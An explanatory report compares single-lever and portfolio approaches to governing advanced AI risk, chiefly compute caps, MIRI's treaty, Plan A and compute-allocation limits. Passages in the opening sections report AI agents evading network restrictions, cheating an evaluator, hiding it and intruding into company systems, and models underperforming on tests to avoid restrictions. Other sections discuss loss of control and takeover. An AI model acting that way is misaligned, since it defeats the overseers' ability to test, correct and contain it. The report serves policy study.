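# Portfolio and single-lever approaches to governing advanced AI risk

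## What are the main levers on advanced AI, and what does relying on one mean?

Governments, AI companies and researchers have five main levers, or kinds of measure, for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They can restrict the computing power used to build it, test models for dangerous abilities, constrain the companies that build them, do technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, and prepare society for harm that the other measures don't prevent. A single-lever approach expects one lever to provide most of the risk reduction and treats the rest as optional or minor. A portfolio approach deliberately invests in several, because any one may fail or leave some risks uncovered.

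Three risks dominate the debate. The most familiar is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

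Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. This is roughly the definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. Between May and July, AI agents (models that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was directing them step by step. The panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human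 Control*, gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but it notes that halting these agents does not prove that people could halt more capable ones.

Concentration of power is the danger that control over AI will give a company, a government or a few individuals power that nobody else can check. Measures against misuse and loss of control can make this danger worse. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that large stocks of computing power are an economic and political resource. Putting them under central control exposes them to abuse by regulators, governments and companies.

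### How developers make a frontier model

Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Data are the texts, images and other examples from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. The main difference for governing AI is that data and algorithms are stored on hard drives and are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that several people cannot use at once, and only a few firms make the advanced ones. Wiblin and Harris (2023) bring this out in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with a leading researcher on compute governance.

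Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months since 2010, and Heim and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

Developers begin building a model by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns in the data, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not, testing as they go. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat interface or a filter for harmful requests, and release it. Some developers offer the model only as a service, while others publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and alter it. After release, people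 use the model, a stage called inference, while the developer monitors its use and issues updates.

In practice, a model also gives better answers when it spends more compute at inference, working through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques of this kind, applied after pre-training. A developer with less compute can take a shortcut called distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies also use their models internally before release, partly to do AI research, so each model speeds up work on the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this feedback as what distinguishes a laboratory's choices about compute from ordinary business decisions.

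### Where each lever acts

Compute restrictions apply earliest, before or during training. They include export controls on chips, licences for large data centres, compute caps (upper limits on the compute for a training run or for AI research) and compute thresholds (amounts of training compute above which some rule applies). Heim and colleagues explain that these restrictions are feasible because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. The chips are hard to hide, sellers and cloud providers can withhold them, and inspectors can count them. A cap can therefore stop a large training run before anyone knows what the model could do, which is an advantage if no test would find the danger.

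However, a FLOP count does not indicate what a model is for. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. A cap low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. A cap on training runs also does not affect existing models or the improvements that users get out of them at inference. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes compute alone as an increasingly limited proxy for risk and proposes evaluations and resilience as complements.

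An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risk. Most evaluations take place late in training and before release. They can identify a dangerous model of any size, including the small specialised systems that a compute cap lets through, but they prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. They also miss whatever the testers did not think to look for, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Loss of control is especially hard to test for because, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), experts do not agree on which capabilities it requires or at what level they become dangerous.

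A model's capabilities can also grow after it is tested. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, collect cases in which users got far more out of a model than its training would suggest by giving it more compute at inference, better tools or restricted data. In one case, a new inference technique let a model with only four billion parameters match much larger reasoning models. A developer who tests before release cannot anticipate every such addition.

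Company governance, often called lab governance, consists of the rules, oversight bodies, audits and staff protections that constrain an AI company's decisions. It can reach every stage, including the internal use of models that nobody outside has seen. It can stop a bad decision, as when a committee blocks a release or an employee with legal protection reports that managers ignored a warning. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Goemans and colleagues, who call this lever entity governance, think it works better as a foundation for other measures than alone. It can turn into box-ticking, and licensing can protect established firms from competitors. It also works poorly where responsibility is scattered. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of open models, which have no company for a supervisor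 to work inside once the weights are public.

Technical safety research differs from the other levers because it restricts nobody. It produces methods for making models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), understanding what goes on inside them (interpretability), and monitoring them in use. Developers apply these methods in training and at inference. If the research succeeds, it would remove some failures at the source, above all those caused by a misaligned agent that no human set out to misuse. But researchers cannot yet give quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Their work also needs compute that a company could otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger models, and the results protect only the systems whose developers adopt them. Even a perfectly obedient model would not prevent concentration of power, and might well assist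 it.

The last lever is societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It lies outside AI development. For example, firms that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep offline backups against cyberattacks. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, including an open model that no regulator reviewed. They are weakest where recovery is impossible, as in extreme loss-of-control scenarios. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harm.

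Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. It is an aim that several levers can serve, so it is not on this list. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes several ways to do it in *How to pace the US frontier*. A government could limit the share of compute that companies spend on improving models, forbid them to do AI research with models less than about nine months old, or set a ceiling on the risk that independent assessors attribute to each company.

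### Three meanings of "single-lever"

Critics of single-lever strategies may have any of three things in mind.

Relying on one lever can mean using it and nothing else, which hardly anyone proposes. The closest item in the AI Futures Project's list is a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards that rule as a stopgap.

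Relying on one lever can also mean giving it the lead and using others to support it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute thresholds should be the main signal for a pause because evaluations cannot account for unknown ways of failing, but it still uses evaluations to recalibrate the threshold as methods improve. The AI Futures Project's follow-up to its stopgap also combines a lead lever with supporting ones. Companies would devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. Auditors would check the shares, and officials would adjust them based on capability measurements.

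A lever can also trigger others. For example, a law might require developers to test any model whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP before releasing it. The compute threshold only identifies which models need a closer look, so the law relies mainly on the evaluation.

An objection that defeats one of these designs may not defeat another. One objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. For example, a harmless model might be trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a dangerous specialised model the size of AlphaFold 2 with less than a thousandth of that. If a ban on models above 10²⁶ FLOP is the only measure, the world loses the harmless model and has no protection against the dangerous one. If other levers support the ban, the harmless model is still lost, but DNA screening or a separate test for biological models may contain the dangerous one. If crossing the threshold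 only triggers a test, the harmless model passes and goes on sale after some delay. This nearly removes the problem of false alarms, but the dangerous model still escapes the test that might have exposed it, unless the law has a second criterion besides compute.

Models may underperform on purpose in tests. This is a serious argument against using compute to trigger evaluations, but it doesn't apply to a flat compute cap, which involves no tests.

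### Three claims inside one charge

The case against relying on one lever contains three claims, though critics tend to present them as one. Each could be true without the others.

The overconfidence claim is that people who rely on a lever come to think it covers more than it does. One could test this by comparing what they expect of the lever with what it has achieved, or by checking whether safety margins shrank after its adoption. Specialists don't seem overconfident, at least in their published work. Heim and colleagues call compute governance one tool among many, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that better algorithms will make its own threshold less effective. If overconfidence exists, it is more likely among legislators and the public, who hear about the lever without the caveats.

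The claim about neglect is a claim about behaviour, that adopting one measure draws money, attention or political support away from the others. This effect is known as crowding out, and budgets and surveys can show whether it happens. It doesn't require overconfidence, since a government that knows a compute cap can be evaded may still have only enough inspectors to enforce the cap. The concern also extends beyond compute. The AI Futures Project worries that badly run risk assessments could crowd out methods that are harder to game. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that a regulator who diversifies too early spreads resources too thin.

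Decay means that the lever itself weakens over time. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold catches less of what it was meant to catch each year. In 2023 Wiblin and Harris estimated that compute governance had a decade or two before dangerous training runs became too small to track. Heim and colleagues add that the effect of cheaper training depends on where the danger lies. It steadily undoes the control if the danger lies in reaching a fixed level of capability. If the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, the leaders will still need enormous amounts of compute, and regulators can still find them. Measurement can settle how fast the decay happens. Decay does harm mainly when regulators are overconfident, because a regulator who expects a threshold to become outdated can revise it.

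### Who leans which way

The clearest compute-first plans, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), come from people who want to halt or sharply slow AI development. The AI Futures Project would begin with simple compute rules and move towards risk ceilings once competent assessors exist. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want a broader portfolio built around model testing. The UN panel makes no recommendations, but it points to the layered safeguards used in aviation and medicine and doubts that such safeguards will be enough for AI.

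Opinion inside the industry moved quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing and says the world lacks them today. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that risk prevention could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within hours. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is closer to a portfolio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who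 Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

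## Why make compute the main lever?

The case for putting compute first is that it is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the long paper that Heim and colleagues' article summarises, made this case. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, identified four relevant properties of compute.

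Compute is detectable because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, excludable because suppliers can withhold chips, and quantifiable because inspectors can count them. A few companies also dominate the hardest steps in its supply chain, which are designing AI chips, making them, and building the lithography machines that print their circuits.

Sastry and colleagues connect these properties to three things a government might want to do. It can see who is developing advanced AI, for example by requiring cloud providers to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. It can influence which systems developers build, by steering compute towards beneficial projects or by slowing progress overall. It can also enforce rules. Physical limits on how chips connect would stop a company from building a cluster big enough for a banned run, and a lock that needs several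 parties' consent could keep a risky run from starting. Governments were already trying some of these ideas in 2024, while others still needed basic research. Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which were desirable.

They wrote that governing compute is "not the whole story of AI governance" and gave small specialised military systems as a case that needs other measures. They also warned that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive method behind today's leading models, biased their analysis towards finding compute important. Their guardrails include exempting small-scale computing, using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and reviewing the controls periodically.

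A UN advisory board (2025) later described compute as one of the most promising places to check what frontier developers are doing. Governments could control where chips go, change how they work, or both.

All this shows that governments can control compute, but not that doing so would make AI so much safer that other measures can take second place. The second claim needs its own argument, and three plans from 2025 and 2026 each give a different one.

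### A treaty against large training runs

The strictest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The institute wants to postpone it until developers can build it safely, and that might take decades. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

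The ban would immediately limit what developers could train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. The institute sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model in a few years than it would now.

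To enforce the ban, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, in any form. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

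Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is generous. Sixteen chips would then take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough to make a banned run unattractive, but only about a week to reach 10²². Anyone with half a million dollars and a willingness to break the rules could therefore do training in the middle band without the required approval. The 16-chip limit is also much stricter than the guardrail that Sastry and colleagues proposed, since a university department or a small company could afford a cluster of this size.

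The institute makes compute the main lever because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities, so a rule that takes effect only after a warning sign may come too late. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be far more intrusive. The institute expects less from the other levers. Regulators who license AI companies know no better than the companies how to align a superintelligence. Better defences would help against some threats, but the institute expects at least one new technology, perhaps a biological weapon, to be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

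This argument is strong for anyone who believes that superintelligence may come soon and that alignment research is not on course to be ready. The institute gives only general reasons for the second belief. It adds that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Readers who think the chance is far lower, or who worry mainly about misuse of existing models, have much less to gain from the treaty, which leaves those models in use.

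A halt must also cover the whole world. The institute estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The institute believes its treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admits that they lack the political will and that a secret state project might defeat the treaty.

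### Plan A: two rivals watching each other's chips

The AI Futures Project published its alternative, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a story that describes, year by year, how the American and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the policy Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to the other's factories. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The chips would then move to licensed data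 centres that the other side could audit, with monitoring equipment that Alexander thinks is a year or two from being ready.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country owned 10 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. At the generous rate used above, those chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under two hours and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about eight days. That gap would defeat a treaty meant to stop every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It is tolerable under Plan A because the plan's designers want the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, and they calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation fails if someone discovers how to build very capable AI with little compute.

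Alexander gives other reasons for not prolonging the deal. Treaties between rivals tend to lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, neither government can be sure the other isn't hiding one.

For these reasons, Plan A would let companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, companies would pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, keep them inside heavily guarded data centres, and use them for alignment research. Controlling compute provides time for the technical research needed to make AI safe.

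The Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects this use of AI as "an irresponsible gamble". It thinks early human-level AIs may fail to solve alignment quickly and may themselves be neither aligned nor controllable. The institute's halt therefore looks better than Plan A to someone who expects a treaty to last and doubts that anyone can contain expert-level AIs, even with guards and monitors. Plan A looks better to someone who holds the opposite views.

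Because Plan A allows data centres to keep growing, the world would have an enormous stock of chips if the deal broke down, and a race could restart very quickly. In response, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's chips if the other breaks the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) points out that this would have to work fast. If detecting a violation took several days, AIs improving AIs might already have become far more capable. The violator could also smuggle out model weights and research results just before losing its data centres, and start the next race ahead.

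Plan A's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments carry it out.

### Limits on how companies use their compute

Both of those plans need China's agreement. The AI Futures Project's proposals of August and November 2026 would also work within one country, and they leave the chips where they are. They restrict how a company divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and capabilities research (making models more powerful).

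The August version sets minimum shares, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise, a company could get around the 70% minimum by asking an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buying the data back.

Regulators often can't tell safety research from capabilities research, and much work is both. If a company had to publish everything it did with its safety share, it would gain little by using that share to improve its models, since competitors would get the results of compute it had paid for. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule seemed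 to be producing mostly safety research. Even then, its modelling assumes that the published work would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so a company with 5% left for capabilities research would in effect have 10%.

The November version caps capabilities research instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) defines that research broadly to include experiments on algorithms, producing training data, training stronger models, and running models in-house for any of these purposes. Each company would log all the work its chips do, who ordered it, and how many chip-hours it took. AI tools and human reviewers would sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Lifland, a colleague of Larsen and Dean, calls these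 reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities and 19% on serving customers. After a reallocation, capabilities get 20% and customers 51%, and the shares for safety research and for systems that monitor for misuse nearly triple. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, by about a year. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and say governments should use the time to put Plan A or the institute's treaty in place.

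A simple calculation, separate from their model, suggests why a percentage cap delays capabilities research for only a limited time. Cutting this research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4, but the company keeps buying chips. Once its total compute has grown by the same factor, capabilities research gets as much compute as it did before the cap. That would take about thirteen months if total compute doubled every six months, and a little over two years if it doubled every year. Capabilities research would still get less compute than it could have without the cap, but it would be back at its old level and growing.

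The AI Futures Project also says that a constant share gives most of the extra time while AIs are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AIs could help with safety research.

Auditing adds another uncertainty. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they think auditors could use additional checks to keep the error to about 6% even for those companies. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

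The United States has only a short lead to use for domestic pacing. The AI Futures Project puts it at 4–8 months over China, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. That is twice the institute's estimate, but neither figure would allow a long halt by one country.

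The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional form of pacing. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level. Only companies that passed that level would face incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving existing models and developing applications. This keeps the benefits of faster progress until there is a known danger, but it relies on someone measuring the danger in time. The institute's researchers doubt that anyone can, which gives them a reason to prefer an unconditional limit.

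In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) makes a case for compute that doesn't depend on how long any cap lasts. A company can evade almost any rule about AI development by obeying it on the chips auditors can see and breaking it on the chips they can't. This applies both to a ban on using new models for AI research and to a requirement that companies monitor their own AIs. Auditors therefore need a complete account of a company's compute before they can enforce much else. Lifland also argues for limiting research compute, not only delaying training runs, because better methods would otherwise pile up unused during the delay and progress would jump when training resumed.

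This seems the most durable reason for starting with compute. Even regulators who thought a 15% cap pointless could use a compute account to check compliance with whatever other rules they chose. But this argument only supports addressing compute first, and doesn't show that compute limits would provide most of the safety.

### What the plans add to compute

None of the three plans relies strictly on a single lever. The AI Futures Project's stopgap comes closest, but the group notes that people would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently despite it, and that companies might prepare training data beforehand.

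The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds a ban on research because, according to the figures it uses, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Its proposed treaty would prohibit work aimed at more capable general-purpose AI but allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. The institute calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative.

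Scher, one of the treaty's four authors, writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that chip controls and research restrictions are both necessary and that neither would be sufficient alone. This is partly because some algorithmic research needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had made about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The treaty allows anyone to keep sixteen without monitoring. Its chip rules would therefore leave the equipment for that kind of research in private hands, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

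Several things make the problem more manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check on them, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated review of a company's code, and auditors stationed permanently in AI companies, as American regulators have stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher informally guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level.

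Even so, the research ban is the weaker half of the treaty, because ideas largely lack the properties that made compute an attractive lever. They are hard to detect, withhold and count, and they don't come from a handful of factories. If AI systems take over most AI research, as Scher expects, a secret project may need few people who could blow the whistle. But monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists.

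Plan A treats algorithms in almost the opposite way, requiring companies to publish their research so that none can get ahead in secret and any country with enough compute can build a comparable model. A hidden project could use the published methods too, which makes it more important to find nearly all the chips. Plan A also depends on confining the AIs and using them successfully for alignment research. If that research fails, the plan gains ten years but offers no safe way to end that period.

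The pacing proposals require auditors and disclosure, and the August version also sets a minimum share for safety research. Larsen and Dean intend their cap to lead to a more lasting policy.

Each plan makes compute the main lever but would fail without its supporting measures, so the charge that compute-first planners have forgotten the other levers doesn't fit these documents. However, the supporting measures often depend, as the compute limits do, on inspectors knowing where the chips are. If a government has a data centre that inspectors never find, it can exceed the training limit, run forbidden experiments and switch off the safeguards there. Adding rules gives little extra protection against this unless some of them, such as rewards for whistleblowers, work even when inspectors don't know where the chips are.

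Another risk is that a legislature will adopt only the part of the proposal that is easiest to write into law, which is likely to be the compute threshold. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP without the research restrictions would turn the proposed portfolio into a single-lever policy.

### Who would control the controllers?

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could concentrate power, threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets. Concentrated power becomes more dangerous as AI spreads through the economy, because whoever can switch off the chips can also shut down much of the economy that depends on them.

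Supporters of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. The comparison holds for the supply chain, since both are physical goods processed in few places, but it holds less well for use. Governments can monitor a nuclear power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. In a data centre, inspectors need some view of the work itself to know whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering millions of ordinary questions.

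*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) applies this worry to Plan A. The plan would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AIs and what the AIs answer. It would allow services that keep no record of users' queries, but limit them to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the 100 billion allowed for services without that protection. It would also ban new open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines. The plan describes in detail how to destroy a rival's chips, but includes no agreed procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the story, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other over the phone.

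One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse if the AI race continued, and that the plan would still work with more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. Another commenter raised a harder problem. For every plan that controls AI while spreading power, there is a nearly identical plan that keeps power with the governments and companies in charge, and those governments and companies would have every reason to choose the second.

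Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) defends the plan by describing what its chip rules require. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as American makers and sellers of addictive medicines do now. Ordinary phones and laptops would need no licence, although governments might have to tax or redesign them if production grew far enough. Alexander expects chip-making, now about as regulated as the average industry, to become one of the most regulated, and expects most people to notice little. But Alexander counts the ban on new open-weight models as a real loss of freedom. Alexander also accepts that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

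That comparison is a better reply to the complaint about licences and paperwork than to the critic, because a register of medicine factories does not let a government see people's conversations or halt another country's economy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that doing nothing would concentrate power even more than a treaty would. It accepts that governments could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers. But on the present course, it expects a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, and others would have few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A treaty would leave time to build institutions first. The institute suggests limiting abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly,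 sharing control among countries and making the process transparent. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of some nuclear research.

Whether these controls are worth the risk of abuse depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is a few years away, the risk of abuse by a treaty body may well be smaller than the risk of a few executives or officials controlling superintelligence. If it is decades away or impossible, the world would live under the controls for all that time to prevent something that wasn't imminent. The proposed safeguards also protect against some abuses better than others. Sharing control between the United States and China makes it harder for either to dominate the other, but it doesn't protect their citizens if the two governments agree to surveil them.

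The objection has much less force against a rule on how companies divide their own compute. Companies keep their chips, and the authorities receive totals and audit reports but no power to switch the chips off. The AI Futures Project counts resistance to abuse as an advantage of such rules over more flexible ones. A government can't easily use a cap that applies equally to every frontier company against one it dislikes, and a secret exemption is fairly easy to expose. If officials ruled on whether each company's risk was acceptable, they could disguise favouritism as expert judgement. The drawback is that the rule gains less time, since the group expects about one year's delay from a 15% cap and ten from Plan A.

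## How quickly does a compute limit lose its hold?

A compute limit fixes how many operations developers may use, but they can raise capability without breaking the limit because they keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. They improve training methods and data, let finished models work longer on a question, refine those models with little extra compute, train models to imitate stronger ones, and build small models for particular jobs.

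A cap would still make a large difference at first. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better methods and data also make each operation three times as useful every year, "effective compute" grows fifteenfold a year. A cap that stopped the growth in compute would remove about three-fifths of that progress, measured in doublings of effective compute. If the yearly gain from methods and data is tenfold instead, the cap would remove only about two-fifths.

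### Better methods and better data

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Two years after governments adopt the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the limit would produce a model that used to take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower that limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to fewer than two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so the two trends together would cut the cost of reaching a given capability about fifteenfold in two years.

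The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave a higher estimate. It combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of capability. It then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. Its central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the range ran from no fall to fiftyfold, largely because the three families gave different values for the effect of compute. The Llama 2 models implied a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one.

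*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It tracks how the least compute needed to reach each level of test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average gave about sixtyfold. A critic in the paper's comments objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3, which later developers could easily beat on efficiency, drove the result. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold was too low and forecast a fall of nearly thirteenfold for one recent DeepSeek model.

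*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the newest and lowest measurement, with efficiency improving 1.57-fold a year at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han trained small models from scratch, combining model designs and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data gave a twelvefold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that many improvements help only larger models, and their experiment left out synthetic data and everything developers do after pre-training.

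These studies partly measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once someone has demonstrated it. That rate matters for a limit meant to stop existing dangerous capabilities from spreading. A limit meant to prevent new capabilities depends on progress at the frontier, which may be slower because nobody has a stronger model to learn from. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate also covers post-training.

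| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after two years | Cap that holds capability constant | Chip limit that does so (16 at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han, small models) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 6.5 |
| 3× (the 2024 study) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.4 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 0.16 |
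| 20× (MIRI's forecast for catch-up) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.04 |

If the cap fell tenfold each year, it would reach the level below which the treaty requires no approval within two years, and even one chip would exceed the limit.

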